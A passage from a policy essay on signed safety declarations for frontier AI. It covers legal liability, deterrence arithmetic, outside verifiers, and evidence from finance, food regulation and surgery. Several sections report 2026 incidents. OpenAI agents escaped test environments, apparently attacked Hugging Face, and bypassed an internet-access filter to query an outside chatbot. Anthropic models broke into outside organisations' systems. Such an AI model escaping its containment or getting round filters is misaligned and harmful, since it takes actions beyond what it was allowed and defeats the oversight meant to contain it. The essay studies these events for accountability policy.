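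The Court also told judges to consider a company's cautionary language, which gives lawyers a reason to surround the stated belief with caveats. *Omnicare* applies directly only to share registrations, although appeals courts have extended its reasoning to ordinary securities fraud. A court or legislature could use it as a model for safety declarations published on a company's website.

### The rule and the penalty in SB 53

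SB 53 bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also bans large developers from making such statements about whether they are following their own safety frameworks (California Legislature). The good-faith exception covers both bans. The state's attorney general enforces the law, and the maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation (BillTrack50).

Suppose an officer reads a one-page summary and sincerely declares that a model is very unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon. Under *Omnicare*, a sincere opinion is not itself an untrue statement of fact, but this one is misleading if readers would have assumed a more serious inquiry. Under SB 53, the officer probably loses the exception, because relying on one page was unreasonable. The attorney general would still have to show that the statement was false or misleading, and the law does not define those words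 for opinions. A court might well look to *Omnicare* for guidance, and the two rules would then often lead to the same result.

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, also sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, but it counts each day that a violation continues as a separate violation. A developer that knowingly left a false transparency report online for 100 days could owe up to $100 million.

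### The cases against OpenAI

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI treated the model as having High cyber capability. Midas argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied.

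That allegation is about conduct, not a claim that the model was safe, but OpenAI's statement that it complied is the kind SB 53 covers. If the framework is ambiguous, the company has a decent argument that its reading was reasonable, which would bring the statement within the exception. A developer can therefore protect itself by writing a vague framework, which the legislature can't have wanted.

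California sued OpenAI under older laws on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges unfair competition and public nuisance. According to the complaint, OpenAI had assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in environments strong enough to hold them. The state alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape for weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

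The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the larger number comes from OpenAI's own reports and does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on these allegations. An OpenAI spokesman said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

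The nuisance claim is about what OpenAI did. The unfair-competition claim concerns safety statements, but those statements describe how the company tests its models and do not declare a released model fit for use. The state can therefore compare "constant oversight" with the monitoring logs. It would have a much harder time disproving a sentence like "we believe the remaining risk is acceptable".

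The California Attorney General lists a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation for unfair business practices, compared with $1 million under SB 53, but the total depends on how a court counts violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 deceptive communications. A safety claim that millions of customers saw could therefore bring a larger penalty under the unfair-competition law. That law also lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other statutes, so a breach of SB 53 could support a case under it.

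Florida's suit is closer to what a fitness claim would cover. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. The June 2026 suit names five OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants and seeks up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)). In September the state asked for a temporary injunction, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026). The alleged harms include self-harm, violence and addiction among users. Eight other states sued over similar harms in October, as Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports. None of these cases concerns a signed declaration, so their outcomes will show only indirectly what a signer would be held responsible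 for.

### How large a penalty would deter a false signature

Suppose the company behind Fettle 4 knows of a serious fault that would take two months to fix. If somebody signs anyway, the company gains B, the profit it would otherwise have lost. The fault comes to light with probability p. If it does, somebody proves the statement false with probability q, and the company then pays a penalty L. On average a false signature costs the company p × q × L, so signing falsely pays whenever

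B > p × q × L

Suppose B is $50 million and p is 0.5. If the statement contains facts that an investigator can check, q might be 0.8, and the penalty must be at least $50 million ÷ (0.5 × 0.8), or $125 million. If the statement says only that the agent is "safe enough", with no agreed standard for what that means, q might fall to 0.1, and the penalty must be at least $1 billion.

The signer separately weighs their own gains and losses. In the earlier example, Fettle's safety lead would lose $200,000 on their shares by refusing to sign.

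| Who gains from the false signature | Gain | Penalty needed if q is 0.8 | Penalty needed if q is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | $50 million | $125 million | $1 billion |
| The safety lead | $200,000 | $500,000 | $4 million |

The safety lead holds shares worth $2 million, so a $4 million fine may be impossible to collect. A legislature could threaten prison or a professional ban instead, but the government would still have to prove its case.

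Even with the higher q, a single maximum penalty under SB 53 would cost the company $400,000 on average, less than 1% of what it gained. Under the FRONTIER Act's daily penalties, a false report would have to stay up for 125 days before the maximum penalty was large enough to deter the company, or 1,000 days if the claim were vague.

Customers can punish a company without proving anything in court. If they would withdraw $60 million of business once the fault came to light, the penalty needed for a vague claim falls from $1 billion to $400 million, which is still large. The threat of losing customers gives the most protection where they have other suppliers to choose from.

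Raising p and q is usually easier than collecting a billion dollars. Raising q from 0.1 to 0.4 cuts the necessary penalty to $250 million, and a drafter can achieve part of that increase by attaching test results and naming the documents the signer read. Better reporting raises p. If California's figures are right, the public had heard of about a third of OpenAI's loss-of-control incidents. A panel that advised Governor Newsom in November 2026 recommended giving developers 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents, and protecting whistleblowers who are contractors or former employees (CalMatters).

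The formula assumes that the signer knows about the fault and decides rationally whether to lie. Many false declarations probably come from people who have talked themselves into believing them, and a penalty for lying does little to deter someone who doesn't think they are lying.

### Who is left to sign

If a legislature tried to reach those people by punishing anyone whose declaration turned out to be wrong, it would drive away some of the best signers first.

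Suppose an engineer gets a $50,000 bonus for signing a declaration but must personally pay $4 million if it is wrong, even if the mistake was honest. A careful engineer puts the chance of being wrong at 2%, calculates an expected penalty of $80,000, and declines. A less careful colleague is wrong 6% of the time but puts the chance at only 0.5%, calculates an expected penalty of $20,000, and signs. The company now has a signer who is three times as likely to be wrong. Someone with no savings might also sign, because nobody could collect the $4 million.

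Raising the bonus to $100,000 would bring the careful engineer back, but it would also give everyone a stronger reason to sign. Careful people make fewer mistakes, which helps them under harsh rules, but they also see the danger more clearly. Britain's fire engineers, who declined to sign for cladding when their insurers withdrew, were not the careless members of their profession.

It is better to tie the heavy penalty to things the signer controls. A signer who lied, or who falsely claimed to have read an annex, should face a heavy penalty. One who skipped an obvious inquiry should face a lighter one. A signer who looked properly and made a reasonable mistake should face none, and the company can compensate the customers. Somebody must be able to find out what the signer did, and governments have handled that very differently in three American systems of self-declaration.

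### Food, software and defence contractors

A US food company normally needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration before it uses a new additive. Since 1958 the law has exempted substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe (GRAS). A company may decide for itself that an ingredient qualifies and need not tell the agency.

In a 2013 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Thomas Neltner and colleagues examined who made those judgments in 451 determinations that companies had voluntarily sent to the agency between 1997 and 2012. Individual employees of the manufacturers made 22% of them, employees of consulting firms the manufacturers had chosen made 13%, and panels picked by the manufacturers or their consultants made 64%. One expert sat on 128 of the 290 panels. The study did not show that the ingredients were dangerous. It covered only determinations that companies had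 chosen to submit, and the researchers estimated that companies had cleared about 1,000 more substances without telling the agency.

In 2022 about 400 people reported falling ill after eating a frozen lentil dish from the American company Daily Harvest, and more than 130 went to hospital. The company blamed tara flour, an ingredient made from the seeds of a South American tree. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced only in 2024 that, in its view, the flour did not qualify as generally recognised as safe. In March 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the FDA to explore ending self-affirmation, which lets companies declare an ingredient safe without notifying the agency. The FDA put on its agenda a rule that would require companies to submit these declarations. The rule would at least let the agency see what companies had declared, though companies could still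 choose the experts who assess safety.

From 2024, the federal government asked its software suppliers to submit a form declaring that they followed certain secure development practices, such as building software in a protected environment and checking it for known weaknesses. The chief executive or an authorised employee had to sign the form, and a wilful lie could be a crime. The declarations covered only how the software was developed, so a company could sign truthfully and still sell software full of security flaws.

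In January 2025 President Biden ordered changes that would have made suppliers submit supporting evidence for the government to check. President Trump removed those provisions in June. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the requirement for the form, saying it was unproven and burdensome and put compliance ahead of real security. Individual agencies may still ask for the form. The budget office was right that the requirement was unproven, but the government had dropped the plan to check the declarations before anyone could learn whether checking would make them useful.

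The US defence department has moved towards more checking. Contractors that handle sensitive information must meet 110 security requirements, and for years they mostly vouched for their own compliance. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that contractors were not consistently taking even basic precautions, such as enforcing strong passwords and requiring a second proof of identity at login.

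Some of the self-assessments were very inaccurate. In January 2021 the contractor MORSECORP gave itself a score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. An outside consultant told it in July 2022 that the true score was −142, but the company did not correct its score until June 2023, three months after receiving a government subpoena. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle a case started by a whistleblower, who received $851,000 of the settlement. A reward that large gives insiders a strong reason to come forward, but SB 53 does not offer whistleblowers a reward.

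The department's new programme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), keeps self-assessment for less sensitive work. Under its schedule, many other contractors must pass an outside assessment from 10 November 2026 and repeat it every three years. A senior official at the contractor must still affirm compliance every year. The contractor chooses and pays the assessor, as food companies do with their experts, but the assessor works from a fixed list. Two competent assessors should usually agree on whether a company requires strong passwords. MORSECORP could be told that its score was wrong by 246 points because it had declared more than that its network was "secure enough".

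### Outside verifiers for AI

Several proposals would have an independent verifier check what AI developers declare. An early version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. A developer could have used a certificate as a defence if sued over harm the model had caused. This would have persuaded developers to volunteer for certification, but it would have done so by reducing L in the deterrence formula. It would also have given them a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

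The FRONTIER Act instead requires a very large developer to hire a licensed verifier and give it unredacted material. Its protections are better than those in SB 813's early version. The verifier must send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't hide a bad one, and must describe any limits on what it could examine. For the separate compliance audit, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result.

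The bill also requires the government to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it has verified turn out not to have achieved acceptable levels of risk mitigation. A verifier can keep its licence by showing that it spotted the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a strong reason to check models thoroughly. It could also lead them to recommend every remedy they can think of, as fire engineers chose the B2 rating when in doubt, and developers would then struggle to tell which recommendations matter. To decide whether to revoke a licence, the government would have to make the same comparison of benefits with catastrophic risk, which nobody knows how to measure.

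Outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer with access like an employee's, can follow a model for months and learn about tests that someone decided not to run. In September 2026 Anthropic announced the first such arrangement, with the consulting firm Accenture, which also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to other companies. NPR found that the press releases about the partnership did not mention this possible conflict of interest.

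Evaluators can depend on AI companies even when they aren't paid in money. The only payment METR takes from AI companies is access to their products without being charged for all the computing power it uses. Even so, it has disclosed that this access and its work with unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship" with them. It shares a research centre with some of their staff, and some people on the evaluation in question have close personal relationships with company employees. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. METR deserves credit for disclosing these conflicts, since readers can allow for them only if they know about them.

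The pool of experts is also small. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with more than a dozen contributors, supports SB 53's approach of letting companies design their own risk management while public bodies verify their claims. According to a note in the report, one contributor has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives incident reports under the law. These moves aren't improper. Robin Bloomfield of the safety consultancy Adelard suggested to NPR that a regulator would have few qualified people left if it disqualified everyone with ties to the industry.

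Newsom's panel proposed licensing auditors and asked the state to consider assigning them to companies itself. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence for assigning them. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported pollution just under the legal limit when it was really above it. For a random group of factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned the auditors, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

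The experiment changed several things at once, so assignment alone may not explain all of the results. A repeat measurement in Gujarat could also settle whether a chimney's smoke was within the law, because the law set a numerical limit on dust. But if California assigned two verifiers to the same frontier model and they disagreed about whether its risk was acceptable, the state could not tell from that alone which had done a poor job.

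Assigning verifiers to developers would still be worth trying because it would remove the verifiers' fear of losing the client. The state could also require developers to provide access for at least 20 business days, which the evaluators' own standard says they often need. A second team could redo a random selection of the checks that have a right answer, such as whether the developer ran the tests it listed and whether it released the build it tested. The state could publish both verifiers' reasons for their judgments about acceptable risk beside the signer's.

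## Whether signing changes behaviour

Independent verifiers and fines mainly guard against signers who lie or sign without checking. Most people who sign for an AI model will probably be honest and fairly diligent, and supporters of attestations hope signing would make them more careful too.

Signing could change behaviour in several ways. Before signing, Fettle's safety lead might ask questions nobody had asked, such as whether anyone had tried the blocker on long scripts. The safety lead might also feel personally bound by the statement. The signed page would stay on the public record, where customers and journalists could quote it against the company, and that might make executives cautious even when a fine was unlikely.

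Signing could also fail to improve safety. If every build needs a signed form, people may start to sign without thinking, much as the Nimrod's safety case became a paperwork exercise. Customers may stop keeping backups because an officer has vouched for the agent. Engineers may concentrate on whatever the statement covers, so that Fettle 4 does very well on the twelve test suites in Annex A but nobody writes additional ones.

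No law in force in the US or the EU requires a company officer to sign a safety declaration for a frontier model, so researchers have no group of legally bound signers to compare with other developers. The evidence comes instead from people filling in forms, executives certifying accounts, surgical teams using checklists, and how AI companies have acted after making other kinds of promises.

### Signatures and cheating

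For years the best-known evidence that a signature can change behaviour was a paper that Lisa Shu and four colleagues published in 2012. In one laboratory experiment, 101 students solved number puzzles for money and then reported their own scores on a mock tax form. Some signed a declaration of honesty at the top of the form before filling it in, some signed at the bottom afterwards, and the rest signed nothing. Of those who signed at the top, 37% exaggerated their scores, compared with 79% of those who signed at the bottom. The researchers thought signing first reminds people of their morals before they have a chance to cheat.

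Their paper also described a field experiment with 13,488 customers of a car insurer. Drivers have a reason to understate their mileage, because insurers tend to charge more to people who drive more. Customers who signed first reported driving about 2,400 more miles than those who signed last.

Governments spent time and money putting the idea into practice, but later experiments did not support it. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six new experiments with 5,794 people. All five of the original researchers joined the team for the last one, which repeated the puzzle experiment with 1,235 participants. That sample gave them a good chance of detecting an effect on the share of people who cheated even if it was only one-seventh as large as the original, but they found none. The two groups' claimed scores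 differed by 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 1.05 in 2012.

Kristal and colleagues also pointed out that the two groups of drivers in the field data had differed by about 15,000 miles on their odometers before the experiment began, which random assignment would almost never produce in groups that large. In 2021 Data Colada, a blog by three behavioural scientists, published strong evidence that someone had fabricated the data. The journal retracted the paper on 13 September 2021 (Mazar, 2023).

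These experiments mostly tested the effect of where people sign. Someone designing an attestation would rather know whether signing helps at all. Kristal and colleagues warned that they had too little evidence to say, and the evidence they had was not encouraging. In both the original puzzle experiment and one of the new ones, people who signed at the bottom behaved much like people who signed nothing. In Guatemala, an extra signature prompt before a tax form did not increase tax collection.

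*Collective Honesty?* reports a more hopeful result from another laboratory, where 2 of the 20 people who signed at the top of a form exaggerated their scores, compared with 9 of the 23 who did not sign. But if one more signer had cheated, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* covers seven preregistered experiments and concludes that a written promise to be honest may reduce cheating, but only slightly.

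The largest experiment suggests that the effect of a promise depends on its content. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld et al., 2024) reports on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States who played an online game in which they could keep more money by evading tax. Some first took one of 21 honesty oaths, and others took none. Ten of the oaths raised tax compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the most effective cut evasion by nearly half. The other eleven had no clear effect, although 44 expert researchers had helped to propose and select the oaths.

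Businesses already use oaths widely, and IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025) gives the Dutch Banker's Oath as an example. But Zickfeld and colleagues found that neither experts nor laypeople correctly predicted which oaths would work best. A lawyer who thinks a particular phrase will make an executive take an AI declaration seriously is therefore probably guessing. Testing several versions on people in similar jobs would be a better basis for choosing the wording.

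The comparison with an AI release is loose in any case. The players knew the true answer and decided alone whether to lie about it for a small sum. Fettle's safety lead doesn't know whether the agent is safe enough, and is more likely to be wrong than to be lying. An oath may remind people to report what they know, but it doesn't help them find out whether an agent is safe enough.

### When chief executives first certified their accounts

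In June 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the chief executives and chief financial officers of 947 large companies to certify under oath that their recent accounts were accurate, or to explain why they couldn't. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act soon extended certification to all listed companies. If executives' signatures change behaviour anywhere, they should do so here, because accounting rules specify in detail what the accounts must contain, outside auditors examine the annual figures, and a false certificate can lead to prison.

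Financial economists looked first at share prices. If investors learned something from a signature, the company's shares should have had an "abnormal return" on the day of signing, which is the part of a share's price change that the movement of the whole market doesn't explain.

Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, studied the 688 companies that had to certify by 14 August 2002. They found no market reaction to companies that certified or to those that missed the deadline. Haslem said this was because the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad" (Yeager, *FSU researcher*, 2007). More than 95% of the companies certified on time, and the rest were bankrupt or already had well-known accounting trouble, so the signatures did little to separate good companies from bad ones.

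Other studies of the same order found that signatures did affect share prices. *CEO's/ CFO's swearing by the numbers* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2006) found that shares in companies that certified returned more than expected on average. The gains were larger at companies that were under investigation, booked revenue aggressively or used Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2005) estimated that 40 banking groups gained between 0.85% and 1% in market value. Banks that were harder for outsiders to judge gained more.

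Both sides may be right. Investors may have learned something from a company's signature only when they didn't already understand the company. Outsiders know little about what happens inside a frontier AI company, so a signature there might influence readers a lot.

But readers can trust an unreliable signal. The economist Benjamin Edelman found in 2011 that websites displaying a trust seal from TRUSTe, a company that did little checking at the time, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as websites without one. The bank investors could have corrected a mistake once they saw later earnings, but people who trust an AI declaration about a rare catastrophe may go years without learning whether they should have.

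Share prices also reflect only what investors believed. *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2007) examines what the companies did, looking for two ways of making profits look higher. A company can do it on paper, for example by assuming that more of its customers will pay their bills. It can also change its operations, by cutting research spending in December or by making more goods than it can sell, which spreads the factory's fixed costs over more units and lowers the reported cost of each. An auditor has trouble objecting to changes in operations because the company has recorded them correctly.

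The researchers used 87,217 annual reports from 8,157 American companies between 1987 and 2005. For each industry and year, they estimated the normal size of accruals, which are paper adjustments to earnings, and treated the unexplained remainder as a sign of manipulation. This remainder had grown for years, but after the Act it was about 1.5% of a company's assets below the earlier trend. Among companies that only just avoided reporting a loss, and so had an obvious motive to cheat, unexplained upward adjustments fell from 7.3% of assets to 5.2%.

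Over the same period, unexplained production costs rose above their trend by about 3.2% of assets, which fits a move towards overproduction and heavy discounting. Such a move is plausible, since 80% of respondents to an earlier survey that Cohen and colleagues cite said they would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. A company that does this may harm its shareholders more than one that adjusts an accounting estimate, and its chief executive can still sign the accounts truthfully.

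The signatures were not the only possible cause of these changes. The Act also created a new regulator for auditors and required companies to assess their internal controls, and the scandals had made people more watchful. Cohen and colleagues decline to attribute the changes to the Act alone.

Later researchers have also questioned the shift itself. Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, supported many of the original conclusions, but found that the trends depended on some choices of method and that companies swapped one kind of manipulation for the other less after the Act than the original study suggested. *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* disputes that there was a swap at all, reporting that both kinds fell at first and that paper manipulation then returned to its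 old level. The drop in paper manipulation soon after 2002 is therefore the best-supported finding, though it may not have lasted.

A narrower reform comes closer to isolating the effect of a personal signature. For financial years starting from April 2008, Britain required the partner in charge of each audit to sign in their own name as well as their firm's. Joseph Carcello and Chan Li reported in 2013 that unexplained accruals then fell and auditors qualified their opinions more often, although audits also became more expensive. The financial crisis happened at about the same time, which makes the result harder to interpret. In 2017 the United States began requiring firms to disclose the partner's name, but not a personal signature. Lauren Cunningham and colleagues found little evidence that audits improved. Signing may have an effect that disclosure doesn't, but two reforms in different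 countries aren't enough to establish that.

An AI company could shift its effort more easily than these firms could, because no rules define what a complete statement must cover. If officers had to sign only for publicly released models, for instance, a company might run its riskiest experiments on models it used internally without making any signed statement false.

### Checklists in the operating theatre

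Surgical teams, unlike most accountants, are responsible for people's lives, and in many hospitals they now go through a safety checklist for each operation. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items, including confirming the patient's identity and the procedure, checking that the patient has had any antibiotics they need, and counting the instruments and sponges at the end.

*A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (Haynes and colleagues, 2009) studied eight hospitals in eight countries that introduced a checklist for surgery. It followed 3,733 patients before the change and 3,955 after. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and complications from 11% to 7%. Hospitals around the world quickly adopted the checklist.

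From July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes in the three months before each hospital introduced a checklist with outcomes in the three months after. Across 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 operations, the death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but either change could easily be due to chance.

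The Ontario result is weaker evidence against checklists than it first appears. The fall in deaths, if real, meant about 60 fewer deaths in three months, and the data are compatible with a reduction of up to a fifth, though not with anything like the near-halving in the eight hospitals. Many of the Ontario operations were also low-risk (about a fifth were eye surgery), so there were fewer deaths for a checklist to prevent.

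Another explanation is that staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Almost all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations. In The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* (2014), Lucian Leape, a patient-safety expert at Harvard, doubts such figures. The hospitals counted their own compliance, and a nurse may be reluctant to record that the surgeon didn't stop to listen.

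Aveling, McCulloch and Dixon-Woods spent 112 hours observing in operating theatres at two British hospitals and one African one, and interviewed 39 staff, for *A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals* (2013). Many staff valued the checklist, but the researchers met some resentment at every site. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* reports that checklist use varied between surgical specialties.

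Other countries had better results. In a Norwegian trial published in 2015, Arvid Haugen and colleagues introduced the checklist to surgical departments in a random order and compared departments that had it with those still waiting. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, though the overall fall in deaths was not statistically significant. Scotland made the checklist part of a national safety programme. The review *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* summarises a study that linked the checklist to a 36.6% relative fall in surgical deaths there. Patients who had not had surgery showed no similar improvement, so a general improvement in care is a less likely explanation. The Scottish researchers could not separate the checklist's effect from that of the rest of the programme.

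A checklist probably saves lives when a team uses it to talk to one another, and probably helps much less when somebody fills it in just for the record. Ontario's reporting rule gave hospitals a reason to report good numbers whether or not the conversations took place. A regulator that counted signed AI declarations would give developers the same incentive.

A developer can copy the useful part of what surgical teams do by having the signer meet the heads of testing and security in person, go through the open doubts aloud, and let anyone present stop the process. This is still harder than the surgical team's job, because the people in the AI meeting may disagree about whether a test measures anything. A surgical team can check in a few seconds whether the patient has had antibiotics, and its members broadly agree that it matters.

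### Promises by AI developers

AI companies have not yet had to sign fitness claims, but they have made many public promises. In 2023, 15 of them agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House, which included ensuring that products were safe before release and protecting their systems from attack. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored these companies and Apple, which signed in July 2024, on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

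A company that guards its weights well but says nothing publicly about it would also score badly, so some of these companies may have behaved better than their scores suggest. The scores also don't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. They do show that companies often gave no public evidence of keeping their public promises, even with their executives' reputations at stake.

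The safety frameworks that AI companies have published look weak. Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one, and others joined later. In 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues assessed the twelve frameworks published by then against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older industries, and gave them scores from 8% to 35%. Companies generally had not set a numerical limit on risk or said what capability would make them pause development. An officer could truthfully declare compliance with such a framework even though it places few limits on what the company may do.

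In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic made an unusual promise to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

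Anthropic's promise lasted less than three years, and the company dropped it when competition made it hard to keep. This is evidence against the theory that a public commitment binds a company. The public record did have some effect, because Anthropic had to change its policy openly and take the criticism instead of quietly ignoring the rule. A signed attestation would be a little harder to escape, because an officer's declaration about one model would still stand after the company rewrote its policy for the next.

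### What prompted the pauses of 2026

Anthropic did pause some of its work a few months later, without the promise. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during badly configured tests. At the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

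OpenAI's pauses also followed incidents. On 20 July the company found that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face. In August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

A month later, OpenAI paused much more of its work. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run bypassed a filter on its internet access on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the decision to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. In both accounts, OpenAI paused the work because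 its agents had done something alarming.

Test results led to other decisions. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly in internal tests. In early August it paused some internal work on the original Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level of OpenAI's own framework. The pause is the best evidence from 2026 that a written commitment can change what a developer does. The company had defined the level in advance, so staff who saw worrying results had a category for them and a reason to demand tighter controls. But the pause came less than three weeks after the discovery about Hugging Face, which may have made people at OpenAI more willing to apply the framework strictly.

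No published account of these pauses gives a signed declaration as the cause. Public statements may still have made the incidents more damaging for the companies. California's lawsuit relies partly on OpenAI's assurances about its test environments, and a company that had given none would have had less to answer for. A signed statement could similarly make it harder for a company to explain an incident away.

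The 2026 pauses are evidence that developers will stop when their own agents break into other people's computers. They provide little evidence about whether signing an attestation makes developers look harder before anything has gone wrong, as it is supposed to. Looking harder beforehand matters most for harms so severe that the first incident would be a disaster.

The company behind Fettle might release hundreds of small updates a year, and it could test the effect of signing by choosing at random which of them need a named signer. If customers later find a serious fault in 10% of unsigned updates and 5% of signed ones, the company would need about 430 updates in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

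No frontier developer releases enough major models for such a trial. A developer could still record, for each release, the questions the signer asked, the tests engineers added in response, and how many days this delayed the launch. If a year passes with no questions, added tests or delays, signing is probably a formality.
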